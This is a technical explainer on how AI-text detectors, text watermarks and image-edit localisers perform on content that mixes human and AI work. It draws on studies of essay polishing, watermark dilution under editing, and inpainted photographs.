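Suppose the threshold γ is 0. If a text's score rises from −3 when fully human-written to +1 when fully AI-written, it reaches the threshold when 3/4 of the text is AI-written. A score that rises from −1 to +3 reaches it at 1/4. Both scores rise at the same rate, so the difference comes entirely from where they started. Text by someone who naturally writes in a smooth, predictable style may start close to the threshold, so a little AI help is enough to get it flagged.

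Lei and colleagues compared how much detector scores change with a text's AI share to how much they vary among texts with the same share. For the best detector they tried, going from no AI to all AI moved the score by about 2.6 times the width of the range covering most texts with the same AI share. An extra 25 percentage points of AI text therefore moves the score by only about 0.65 of that width, which ordinary differences between texts can easily hide. For DetectGPT, an older method, going from no AI to all AI moved the score by only 1.5 widths.

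### Light and heavy polishing

Early tests on entangled text gave similar results. In 2025, Saha and Feizi took 300 human texts of six kinds and asked five AI models to polish them. Four instructions specified a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven specified a percentage of words to change, from 1% to 75%. After removing versions whose meaning had changed too much, they had 14,713 polished texts, which they called APT-Eval.

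Researchers set the threshold of each of twelve detectors to give the best accuracy on purely human and purely AI texts, then ran the detectors on human texts that AI had polished. Depending on the detector, 10% to 75% of the texts minimally polished by GPT-4o were flagged as AI-written. GLTR, which uses word ranks as Log Rank does, flagged 7% of the originals but 41% of the texts that GPT-4o had polished to an "extremely minor" degree.

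More AI polishing often made little difference to detection rates. RoBERTa-large flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% when the instruction was to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was to change 75%. The choice of polishing model could matter more. On average, detectors flagged 45% of texts with extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, compared with 25% to 32% for the newer models, so a student using an old free model was more likely to be flagged than one who asked a newer model for the same help.

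These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The detectors date from early 2025, and the instructions give only a rough idea of how much each text changed, since a model told to alter 1% of the words may alter more. Removing heavily changed texts also narrowed the gap between "minor" and "major" polishing. But APT-Eval did expose a problem with detectors designed to choose between two answers. When Thai and colleagues ran the Pangram detector of the time, which had this design, on these texts, nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, whereas EditLens's scores increased with the level of polishing.

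### Products in use

Newer products do respond to how much the AI did. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology and gave Gemini 3 Flash three tasks of increasing scope. These are the shares flagged among the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate chatbots:

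| What the AI did | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Rewrote the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| Rewrote it with the full article as context | 80% | 45% |
| Wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |

The share of texts flagged rises at every step, and none of the originals are flagged. Karr and colleagues treat the first kind of rewriting as a stand-in for the language help that many guidelines allow, and conclude that detectors flag acceptable editing. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, and nobody checked how much it changed. A student who asks only for corrected spelling would probably have a lower than 64% chance of being flagged.

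Further AI processing can also make a text much harder to detect. After the researchers ran all the AI versions through the humanising program Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than 4% of them. A student who had an AI write the whole abstract and then disguised it was therefore much less likely to be caught than one who only had an AI improve a human draft.

Turnitin, which many universities use to check for plagiarism, estimates what percentage of a text is AI-written. Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University and founder of an AI company, submitted 81 essays that ranged from fully human to fully AI-written. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but its percentages for the mixed essays were consistently wrong. They were often too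 high when the true AI share was between 15% and 40%, and they were too low when it was between 70% and 100%.

Turnitin's reporting rule could account for some of the error at the low end. The company doesn't report scores below 20%, to avoid unfounded accusations, so an essay that is 15% AI gets either no score or one that is too high. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, reasonably replied that the scores at least moved in the right direction and that a small set of artificially mixed essays may not represent real submissions. The study supports using the score to distinguish essays with a little AI text from those with a lot, but a university that permits "up to 30% AI" could not rely on it to enforce the limit.

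### What to do with "Mixed"

Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "Mixed", and anyone calculating an error rate has to decide whether that counts as a detection. The research group Epoch AI had to make this choice in a test published in August 2026, although none of the test passages were mixed. The test used 495 human passages by 99 authors, 297 AI passages written from a short prompt, and 297 in which the AI imitated one of the authors after reading five samples.

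Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses, so Pangram missed 10.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 10.8%. If "Mixed" counts as a detection, the figures fall to 6.1% and 8.8%. Pangram labelled 12 passages "Mixed" and GPTZero 6, although AI had written every word. A "Mixed" verdict can therefore mean that the detector failed to classify a fully generated text clearly, so it does not give a teacher proof that the student wrote part of the essay.

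Neither product called any of the 495 human passages mixed, but those passages came from well-known, published authors. Ordinary applicants' writing may be misclassified more often. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The false positive rates were very low when only "AI" counted as a flag. They rose when "Mixed" also counted, and Pangram's rose much more than Epoch AI's test would suggest. GPTZero's rate rose roughly tenfold when "Mixed" counted and low-confidence verdicts were also accepted.

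The newer Pangram 4 gives three fractions for each text: AI-written, AI-assisted and human. To get a single verdict, *IdeaLens* (2026) follows Pangram's own technical report and calls a text AI if

AI-written + ½ × AI-assisted ≥ 0.5.

An essay that is entirely AI-assisted scores 0.5 and counts as AI. If 10% of it is human-written and the rest is AI-assisted, it scores 0.45 and counts as human. The weight of one half for AI-assisted text is a convention, and a school that permits editing would have good reason to set it to zero.

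### Matching the threshold to the rule

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. A university receives 1,000 essays. Students wrote 600 without AI, had AI edit 300, and had AI generate 100. The university's detector flags 1% of the human essays, 40% of the edited ones and 95% of the generated ones:

600 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.95 = 6 + 120 + 95 = 221 flags.

If the university bans all AI use, only 6 of the detector's 221 flags (3%) are wrong, although it also misses 180 edited essays and 5 generated ones. If the university allows editing, 126 of the same 221 flags (57%) fall on permitted work.

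The share of flagged essays that are permitted also depends on the mix of essays. If students had AI edit 380 essays and generate only 20, the same detector would flag 177 essays, and 158 of them (89%) would be permitted work. An advertised false positive rate of 1% would still be accurate, because it covers only essays written without AI.

The university could instead move the threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lower threshold flags 3%, 85% and 99% of the three groups, and a higher one flags 0%, 5% and 90%.

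| Threshold | Total flags | Wrong flags if all AI is banned | Wrong flags if editing is allowed | Generated essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 372 | 18 (5%) | 273 (73%) | 1 |
| Middle | 221 | 6 (3%) | 126 (57%) | 5 |
| High | 105 | 0 | 15 (14%) | 10 |

The high threshold suits a rule that allows editing, although it misses five more generated essays than the middle threshold. It would be a poor choice under a total ban because it would miss 285 of the 300 edited essays.

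Thai and colleagues set EditLens's threshold at 0.039 to separate human text from text with any AI involvement, with an accuracy of 93.8%. They set it at 0.960 to separate fully generated text from everything else, with an accuracy of 96.4%. An essay that scores 0.5 is well above the first threshold and well below the second, so it would be classified as involving AI but not as fully generated.

Moving the threshold helps only if edited texts get scores between the two extremes. The older Pangram gave nearly all texts scores at one extreme or the other, so even with its threshold at 0.001 it reached only 80.7% accuracy on the "any AI" question. Karr and colleagues found that moving the threshold had little effect in newer versions either. On rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share flagged by Pangram only from 85% to 80%, and the share flagged by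 GPTZero from 49% to 48%.

A threshold that works on one collection may also be wrong for another. Shan and colleagues used the released 3-billion-parameter version of EditLens and found that the best thresholds for their texts were 0.16 between human and edited and 0.63 between edited and generated. *IdeaLens* sets the threshold for the same version at 0.828, well above both, so that it flags only 1% of 80,000 human documents. A university that wanted to ban all AI help and keep false accusations to 1% might therefore have to set the threshold so high that most edited essays would pass. It could check by running the detector on essays its students wrote before 2022 and on AI-edited copies of them.

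## What is left of a text watermark after human and AI writing are mixed?

A text watermark survives light editing and some mixing with human writing, but its signal fades as people add or change words. The remaining signal is evidence of which words a model picked, not of whose ideas they express. Watermarks have a clear advantage over the detectors described so far because their false positive rate can be calculated mathematically, so setting a threshold doesn't require testing it on a collection of human essays.

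Google marks text from its Gemini models with SynthID-Text, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of it for Claude. Most research on mixed texts uses a related method, the Gumbel-max watermark, because its mathematics is simpler. Both belong to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

### How the Gumbel-max watermark works

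A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token v a probability p_v, and normally a random number settles the choice. With a Gumbel-max watermark, a secret key settles it in two steps:

1. A function takes the key, the last few tokens and a candidate v, and returns a number R_v between 0 and 1. The same inputs always give the same number, but to anyone without the key the numbers look random.
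2. The model picks the candidate with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v).

Suppose a model has written "The plan" and gives "failed" a probability of 0.6 and "collapsed" 0.4. If the key yields R = 0.5 for "failed" and R = 0.8 for "collapsed", their values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57, so the model writes "collapsed", which has the higher value.

The numbers differ after other words, and overall the model still picks "failed" 60% of the time. This is because choosing the largest R^(1/p) is the same as choosing the smallest −ln(R)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes at random, p times an hour on average. A bus that averages 0.6 arrivals an hour comes before one that averages 0.4 in 60% of cases.

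To test a text, the detector recalculates R for each token that actually appears and adds up a score:

S = Σ −ln(1 − R_t).

In unmarked text, the R values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each term has an average and standard deviation of 1. A text of T tokens therefore scores about T, give or take √T. Marked tokens tend to have high R values, so each adds more than 1 on average. The size of this excess depends on how the model's probability is spread across the candidate tokens. Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025) show in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* that the average excess is at least 0.5 when no candidate has a probability above one half. If one candidate is certain, the model picks it whatever its R value, and the excess is zero.

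SynthID-Text replaces this rule with a tournament. It draws candidate words from the model's probabilities and pairs them, and keyed values of 0 or 1 determine which word in each pair advances to the next round. The detector can average the keyed values of the words in a text and check whether the average is too high to be due to chance.

The detector needs the key, but not the prompt or the model. Most people therefore cannot test a text for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational bodies. A university with access could still test only for Anthropic's models, because each company has its own key.

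### Dilution

Suppose that m of a document's T tokens are marked and that each adds an average excess d. The expected score rises from T to T + m·d, while chance still moves it by about √T. Measured in standard deviations, the signal is

m·d / √T.

Human words don't cancel the watermark, but each one adds noise.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *TextSeal*, using a watermark developed at Meta. TextSeal is a version of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys, because with a single key the same prompt always produces the same answer. It also gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. The researchers placed marked answers of 400 tokens inside unmarked Wikipedia text. Once the document was about 4,000 tokens long, a test of the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01. That threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations,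 a score that 1% of unmarked texts would reach by chance.

Putting those figures into the formula gives an excess d of about 0.37 per marked token. The signal at other lengths follows from it:

| Document length (tokens) | Marked share | Signal (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 7.4 |
| 4,000 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 1.4 |

The signal can also be written as share × d × √T, where T is the number of tokens, so a fixed share of marked text gets easier to detect as the document gets longer. Halving the share quadruples the length required. To reach 2.3 standard deviations with d at 0.37, a fully marked text needs about 40 tokens, a half-marked one about 160, and one with a 10% share about 4,000. A university that wanted at most one false alarm per 1,000 human essays would need nearly 7,000 tokens to detect a 10% share, which is longer than most student essays.

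These lengths are probably too optimistic for everyday text. For the dilution test, Sander and colleagues chose settings that strengthened the watermark by making the model's word choices more varied. In another of their tests, TextSeal detected only 63% of 6,000 unedited answers averaging about 150 tokens, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Searching for the marked passage

If the marked words are close together, a detector can avoid most of the dilution by testing parts of the document separately. TextSeal's search slides windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on across the text, moving each by half its length at a time. A document of 12,000 tokens has about 960 such windows. One of so many windows may score high by chance, so the search multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of windows.

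A solid block of 400 marked tokens is still easily detectable after that correction. With d at 0.37, an unmarked passage of the same length would score that high less than once in a billion times. In the experiment, the regional search still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens, three times the length at which the whole-document test failed.

Sander and colleagues then cut the 400 tokens into equal pieces and scattered them through an 8,000-token document. The whole-document test gave a p-value of about 0.1 regardless of the number of pieces, because it only adds up scores. The regional search found the watermark when it was split into up to three pieces, but was weaker with five, when each piece had only 80 tokens.

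The reason is that a document of 8,000 tokens has about 640 windows, which can form 43 million different sets of three but almost 900 billion sets of five. With d at 0.37, the 400 marked tokens together have a score that unmarked text would reach about once in 70 billion times. That score remains significant after correcting for 43 million sets, but not for 900 billion.

Sander and colleagues also suggest that the search could confidently find 800 marked tokens split into five pieces within a document of 100,000 tokens, at an excess of 0.2 per token. That looks too optimistic, because unmarked text would reach such a score by chance about once in 20 million tries, and the search would have to correct for more than 10¹⁷ possible sets of five windows. Their estimate comes from a rule of thumb that leaves out constant factors.

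Pieces are usually much smaller in real co-writing. In the AITDNA texts, authorship switched about once every twenty words. Twenty words is roughly 27 tokens, so the signal from each run would be about 0.37 × √27 = 1.9 standard deviations, which is too weak to detect even before correcting for the search. A long enough text could still show that it contained a watermark, but the search could not reliably pick out individual runs.

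### Why scattered edits do so much damage

Editing removes more of the watermark than the number of changed words suggests. The detector scores each token using R, a number calculated from that token and the few before it, so changing any of them gives an unrelated number. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the function uses the m preceding tokens, one changed token can spoil m + 1 scores.

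Suppose each score depends on five tokens, the current one and the four before it. If someone changes 10% of the tokens at random, a score survives only if all five of its tokens do, which happens with probability

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

Changing 100 tokens at random in a text of 1,000 spoils about 410 scores. Changing 100 consecutive tokens would spoil only 104, the scores of the changed tokens and of the four tokens that follow.

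| Tokens changed at random | Scores left intact | Signal in a 1,000-token text (d = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 11.7 |
| 10% | 59% | 6.9 |
| 20% | 33% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.4 |

A long text that AI wrote in full stays detectable after a fair amount of random editing, but not after someone changes every other word. Anthropic similarly expects that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, while replacing every word will. Real editors don't change words at random. Rewriting the introduction and leaving the rest alone damages the watermark far less than changing a word in every line.

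### Estimating how much of a text is marked

A university that allows "up to 30% AI" needs to know how much of a text AI wrote, not just whether AI was used. Li and colleagues show that only some watermarks allow such an estimate. They treat a share ε of the scores in a mixed text as still containing the watermark, and the rest as looking like scores from unmarked text.

For Gumbel-max, unmarked tokens have R values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction x of them lies below x. The fraction of all R values below x in a mixed text is therefore

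(1 − ε)·x + ε·F(x),

where F(x) is the fraction of marked tokens with values below x. Marked tokens rarely have very low values. If the model was choosing between two equally likely words, F(0.05) is only 0.0025. Very low values therefore come mostly from unmarked tokens, and counting them gives an estimate of ε.

Take a text of 1,000 tokens. If none were marked, about 50 would have R values below 0.05. If the detector finds only 30, a simple estimate of the marked share is 1 − 30/50 = 40%. This is slightly too low, because a few marked tokens also have low values, especially where the model had little choice. Li and colleagues correct for it by measuring fully marked text from a comparable open model. If 1% of the values in that text are below 0.05, the estimate becomes

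(0.05 − 0.03) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 50%.

The count of 30 could easily have been 25 or 35 by chance, which would move the simple estimate by 10 percentage points. The best version of the method therefore uses all the R values, weighting each according to how well it separates marked from unmarked tokens. Li and colleagues prove that, apart from error in measuring the marked text, no other method that relies on these values can do better in general by more than a constant factor.

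They tested it on text from three open models, with watermarked and unwatermarked tokens mixed at random. The average error was about 0.4 percentage points for news-like text when the models sampled from their full range of probabilities. It rose to between 2.6 and 7.5 points at a setting that favours the most likely words. A method that labelled each token and counted the labels was off by 20 to 26 points at the first setting. Errors as small as 0.4 points are possible only when the estimate uses tokens from many texts. For a single 500-token essay, chance alone would typically cause an error of several points.

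The estimate also measures the share of intact scores, which can differ from the share of the text that AI wrote. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens in an AI text at random, AI still wrote 90% of it, but the estimate would be about 59%. A rule that allows up to 60% AI text would wrongly pass it.

### Why green-red lists cannot reveal the share

Another kind of watermark divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before every word, again using a key and the preceding tokens. Unlike Gumbel-max, this method changes the model's word probabilities, raising those of all the green words. Someone who doesn't know the lists uses green words at the rate expected by chance, so a text with many more than that probably came from the watermarked model.

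Each token now gives only a yes or a no. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and call the fraction of green words in marked writing the strength μ. A mixed text then has an expected green fraction of

0.5 + ε·(μ − 0.5).

If 60% of the words in a text are green, the marked share could be 25% with a strength of 0.9 (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6), 50% with a strength of 0.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6), or 100% with a strength of 0.6. More text would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not help to choose among these explanations.

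A checker who knew the watermark's strength could work out the share of marked tokens, but the strength varies from text to text. A model writing a poem can choose green words much more often than a model listing the planets, and the checker doesn't know what probabilities the model assigned. Li and colleagues prove that the share cannot be recovered for this kind of watermark when marked and unmarked tokens are mixed evenly through the text. If the marked words are all in one passage, a detector can still look for a stretch with unusually many green words. The proofs do not cover SynthID-Text, so they leave open how well anyone could estimate the share in a text by Gemini or Claude.

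### Which tokens are marked?

Identifying which individual words are watermarked is harder still. If a model using Gumbel-max chose between two equally likely candidates for a token, a marked token is at most twice as likely as an unmarked one to have any given R value, even one close to 1. If only 1% of the tokens in a text are marked, the best possible score therefore raises the odds that a token is marked from 1:99 to 2:99. With N equally likely candidates, the factor can never exceed N, and it comes close to N only when R is extremely close to 1.

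Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, worked out what this means for three tasks:

- Detection means deciding whether any watermark survives in the text.
- Discovery means finding at least one surviving token, with almost no false finds among those selected.
- Classification means sorting nearly all the tokens correctly.

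Suppose that as the text length n grows, the marked share shrinks as n^(−a), the total probability the model gives to words other than its most likely one shrinks as n^(−b), and the number of rare alternatives grows as n^c. Detection is possible if a + b < 1 and 2a + b < 1 + c. Discovery has a stricter requirement and is possible if a + b < 1 and a < c.

For example, take n = 10,000, a = 0.6, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5. About 40 tokens are marked, the likeliest word has a probability of about 84%, and there are about 100 rare alternatives. Both conditions for detection hold, but a is greater than c, so discovery fails. A detector could establish that a watermark survives without being able to point to a single word. (The boundaries strictly apply only as n grows without limit, so the example is a rough guide.)

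Classification is impossible for every combination of a, b and c, because some marked tokens have scores that look exactly like chance, and a rule loose enough to include them also lets in many unmarked tokens. The proof covers rules that judge each position by its own score, including Blanchet and colleagues' method, SPOT. SPOT selects as many of the highest-scoring tokens as it can while keeping the estimated proportion of unmarked tokens among them below a limit.

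Rules that pool neighbouring scores can do much better if the marked words form passages. One such method, WISER, by Bonnerjee and colleagues, is based on the idea that removing the marked passages should leave scores that look like chance. WISER first cuts a text of n tokens into blocks of about √n tokens and keeps the blocks with unusually high total scores. It then joins neighbouring blocks, drops very short runs and widens the remaining ones a little. Finally, it adjusts the ends of each passage so that the scores outside look as unmarked as possible.

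Each test text had 2,500 tokens and five watermarked passages of increasing length. Bonnerjee and colleagues measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true passages divided by the total text covered by either, so a perfect score is 1. With a Gumbel-max watermark, WISER averaged between 0.94 and 0.97 across six language models. The best of three rival methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.87 and also reported many false passages.

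WISER needs watermarked passages, and gaps between them, that are long compared with its blocks, which are about 50 tokens in a text of this length. It may miss a shorter passage or merge two passages separated by a short human sentence. Blanchet and colleagues found that SPOT located the surviving marks better than WISER when edits were scattered at random. WISER therefore suits an essay with pasted AI paragraphs, and SPOT suits an AI text that someone has edited throughout, though neither can label every word correctly.

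### When AI polishes a human draft

A chatbot that corrects an essay usually returns the whole text, so it has technically generated every word, but most of those words are copies to which the model gave a probability close to 100%. If it gives the original word a probability of 99% and copies it, that token adds an average excess of 0.0065, compared with 0.37 for a typical token in Sander and colleagues' dilution test.

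The difference shows in an invented essay of 500 tokens. Assume an excess of 0.37 for each new token and 0.0065 for each copied one:

| What the AI did | New tokens | Signal (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread the essay | 20 | 0.5 |
| Reworded half of it | 250 | 4.2 |
| Translated it | 500 | 8.3 |

The proofread essay would pass as unmarked. Its true signal may be even lower than the table suggests, because a misspelt word often has only one correct spelling, which leaves the model no choice. The translation's signal may also be lower, since the original text limits the model's choice of words.

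Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release could give a human-drafted document an AI signature. The risk is real for translation, because Claude chooses every word, but small for formatting and light corrections, which Anthropic expects may leave too few marked words to detect. The risk from a thorough clean-up is somewhere in between. A positive result cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

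Watermarks therefore suit a rule about wording better than a rule about authorship. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation has a strong watermark even though the student supplied every idea in it. An essay that another student writes entirely in her own words has no watermark, even if she got its argument from Claude.

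## Can a detector find the AI-made part of a real photograph?

Software can often find the AI-made part if the editing tool changed only the pixels in that part. If the tool rebuilt the whole picture, most software cannot locate the new part, although it may still detect that AI was involved. Small edits are the hardest to find.

### How AI gets into a photograph

A user can erase or insert an object by inpainting, replace the sky or the whole background, or have an app relight a person to suit a new scene. An AI upscaler enlarges a photograph by adding invented fine detail. In compositing, the user pastes in an element from another picture, and a second program may adjust its colours to match. With an instruction-based editor, the user types a request instead of marking a region, and the software selects which pixels to change.

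Many current generators edit a compressed version of the photograph:

1. An encoder turns the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers.
2. The generative model replaces the part of the grid that corresponds to the marked region.
3. A decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels.

The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. Even if the model leaves the rest of the grid alone, the decoder redraws that part too, slightly changing it from the original. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) calls such a picture fully regenerated. Some tools, including Adobe Firefly in Photoshop, then copy only the new region into the original photograph, producing a spliced picture. If someone erases a passer-by from a street scene, both versions look much the same, but the whole street has changed slightly in the fully regenerated one.

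The change follows a pattern. The encoder has too little room to store the random noise of a camera sensor. If the autoencoder learns to minimise squared error, its best output for a code z is the average of all the photographs x that share that code, and

Var(x) = Var(average for z) + E[Var(x | z)].

The last term is the variation the code leaves out, mostly fine noise. The rebuilt picture therefore has less fine variation than the original. Real autoencoders also have other training goals, but Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu found the same loss of detail in practice (*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, 2026). In their inpainted photographs, 43% of the total pixel change lay outside the edited region.

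### The inpainting exchange

Nebioglu and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors react to the new content or to this trace in the background. They used 30,000 photographs of faces, streets, rooms and other scenes, each with an inpainted version. They then made a third version of each by restoring the original pixels outside the edited region:

exchanged = M × inpainted + (1 − M) × original,

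where M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The AI-made content is the same in both edited versions, and all three versions went through the same JPEG compression. These are the shares of edited photographs that five detectors flagged:

| Detector | Ordinary inpainting | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 83% | 10% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 86% | 12% |
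| Corvi2023 | 89% | 11% |
| DDA | 98% | 20% |
| B-Free | 98% | 65% |

Hive wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the real photographs, so a positive result from it was still informative. A negative result meant little, because nine in ten of the exchanged photographs passed. (The researchers tested the two commercial services on only 1,000 images each.)

Further tests with Corvi2023 suggest that the background causes the failure. The detector flagged 1% of untouched photographs, but 91% of the same photographs after they had passed through an autoencoder, with no generated content added. When the researchers put the real content back into the edited region and kept the rebuilt background, it flagged 88%, almost the same as for ordinary inpainting. The seam around the region doesn't explain the failure, since softening it raised Corvi2023's accuracy on exchanged photographs only from 55% to 59%,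 and guessing would give 50%.

An editor can benefit from this trick without knowing about it. Photoshop's Generative Fill preserves the original background by default, and similar features in many other tools offer this as an option. Corvi2023's accuracy was 58% on pictures straight from Generative Fill.

The generated content itself carries some evidence that AI made it, but locating that content is a large part of the problem. A classifier given only crops of the edited region reached 89% accuracy, while the best of four classifiers trained on whole exchanged photographs reached 75%.

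The same trace can also cause false alarms. Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, passed the backgrounds of real photographs through an autoencoder without editing anything. At the threshold they chose for their collection, B-Free flagged 94% of these pictures, compared with 35% of the untouched ones. It also tended to give them higher AI scores than photographs in which AI had inserted or removed an object. A detector could therefore rate a genuine photograph that has been through an AI-based app as more suspicious than a doctored one.

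People also notice some of the trace. Nebioglu and colleagues showed single images to 153 participants, who recognised 64% of the ordinary inpainted photographs as edited and 56% of the exchanged ones. This difference was largest for images in which the autoencoder had subtly distorted faces outside the edited region, and almost disappeared for indoor scenes without faces. Participants also wrongly judged 28% of the real photographs to be edited.

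### From patches to a mask

A localiser is a detector that returns a mask, a map of the pixels it considers edited. Uluirmak and Kurban built one called BG-RIFT, which works as follows:

1. It resizes the photograph to 512 × 512 pixels.
2. One neural network divides the picture into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and describes each patch with a list of numbers. It then merges neighbouring patches in stages, which gives descriptions at four scales.
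3. A second network receives a filtered copy of the picture. The filters subtract from each pixel a value predicted from its neighbours, which removes most of the scene and leaves mainly noise and edges.
4. The program combines the two sets of descriptions. The coarse scales help to identify objects, and the fine scales help to place their outlines.
5. It estimates whether each location belongs to the main subject, the background or the boundary between them.
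6. With the help of that estimate, it gives every pixel a probability of having been edited. A threshold turns the probabilities into a mask.

During training, the program compares its masks with the correct ones and adjusts the networks to reduce the error. The noise filters were unnecessary, since BG-RIFT's AUC for recognising edited pictures was 0.951 without them and 0.949 in the full version. Prior training on ordinary photographs mattered far more, and leaving it out lowered the AUC to 0.772.

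Resizing can leave very little of a small edit. The erased pistol that covered 0.5% of a news photograph would occupy only about 1,300 pixels at 512 × 512. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) scores pictures on an even coarser grid of 28 × 28 patches, where the pistol would cover about four. A patch counts as edited if the edited region covers at least half of it, and patches that are partly covered but less than half are excluded from scoring.

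Researchers usually grade a mask by its overlap with the true edited region. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels in both by the number in at least one. Pixel F1 is the F1 score calculated over individual pixels. Suppose AI edited 10,000 pixels and a localiser marks 8,000, of which 6,000 are correct. The IoU is 6,000 / 12,000 = 0.5. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6, so F1 is 0.67. For the same mask, F1 is always at least as high as IoU.

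A program can get a high overlap score without finding any evidence of editing. If AI replaces a whole background, marking everything except the subject gives a perfect F1 score. Uluirmak and Kurban found that this shortcut scored only 0.08 when AI had inserted or removed an object. The best localiser they trained reached 0.44 on those edits, so even its masks were often badly wrong.

### Spliced and fully regenerated pictures

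Mareen and colleagues tested localisers on both kinds of picture. Their collection has nearly 272,000 edits of about 3,100 photographs, and they kept roughly a tenth of it for testing. Only one other collection they knew of, SAGI, made the same distinction. They also trained two of the localisers further on fully regenerated pictures. The scores are average pixel F1:

| Localiser | Spliced | Fully regenerated | Fully regenerated, after further training |
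|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 | Not tested |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 | About 0.75 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

CAT-Net looks for traces of JPEG compression. In a spliced picture, only the original part keeps the photograph's compression history. Rebuilding the whole picture removes much of the difference between the two parts.

Further training works well mainly for familiar generators. After training only on edits by the FLUX.1 family, TruFor reached an IoU of 0.83 on pictures from one FLUX.1 model but 0.07 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2. Training on a narrow set of edits can also cause other errors. A version of TruFor trained only on edits to objects marked an unedited tennis racket as edited and missed the altered sign behind it.

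Whole-image detectors have the opposite weakness and consistently fail on spliced pictures, so Mareen and colleagues didn't report results for those. The detectors do better on fully regenerated pictures, where B-Free had an AUC of 1.00 for two older generators and 0.85 to 0.88 for the FLUX.1 models when the edits were to objects. Anyone checking a photograph therefore needs both kinds of tool. If the whole-image detector flags a picture and the localiser finds nothing, the picture could be entirely generated, contain a small edit, or be a real photograph that an app re-encoded.

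A localiser can also mark the real part of a picture as fake instead of the altered part. Uluirmak and Kurban found that localisers trained on older forgeries tended to mark the real person in front of a replaced background, because the person looked pasted in.

### Size and kind of edit

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors, all trained on wholly synthetic images, on about 337,000 inpainted ones. When the edited region covered less than 5% of the picture, all three did little better than guessing. They did substantially better when it covered more than 20%, but the best one matched its performance on fully generated images only when the region covered about 65%.

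How much size matters depends on the background. The edits in the exchange experiment, which came from an earlier benchmark called Semi-Truths, had a median size of about 4% of the picture. These are the shares that B-Free flagged:

| Edited area | Ordinary inpainting | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

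When the trace is present, the size of the edit hardly matters, because the detector can use the whole picture. B-Free flagged only about 2% of real photographs in this test, so its 51% detection rate on the smallest edits is far better than chance, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe it as chance level.

For the kind of edit, the cleanest comparison comes from Uluirmak and Kurban. They compared each edited photograph with a control that had undergone similar processing without the edit, so a detector couldn't succeed merely by recognising the processing. These are the AUCs of Mesorch, the strongest existing detector they retrained:

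| Edit | AUC |
|---|---|
| Subject pasted onto another real photograph | 0.99 |
| Background generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.97 |
| Subject relit and background generated | 0.99 |
| Background object removed or inserted | 0.78 |
| Background generated by Kandinsky 2.2, absent from training | 0.99 |
| Background generated by SDXL, absent from training | 0.87 |
| Background generated by FLUX.1 Fill, absent from training | 0.84 |

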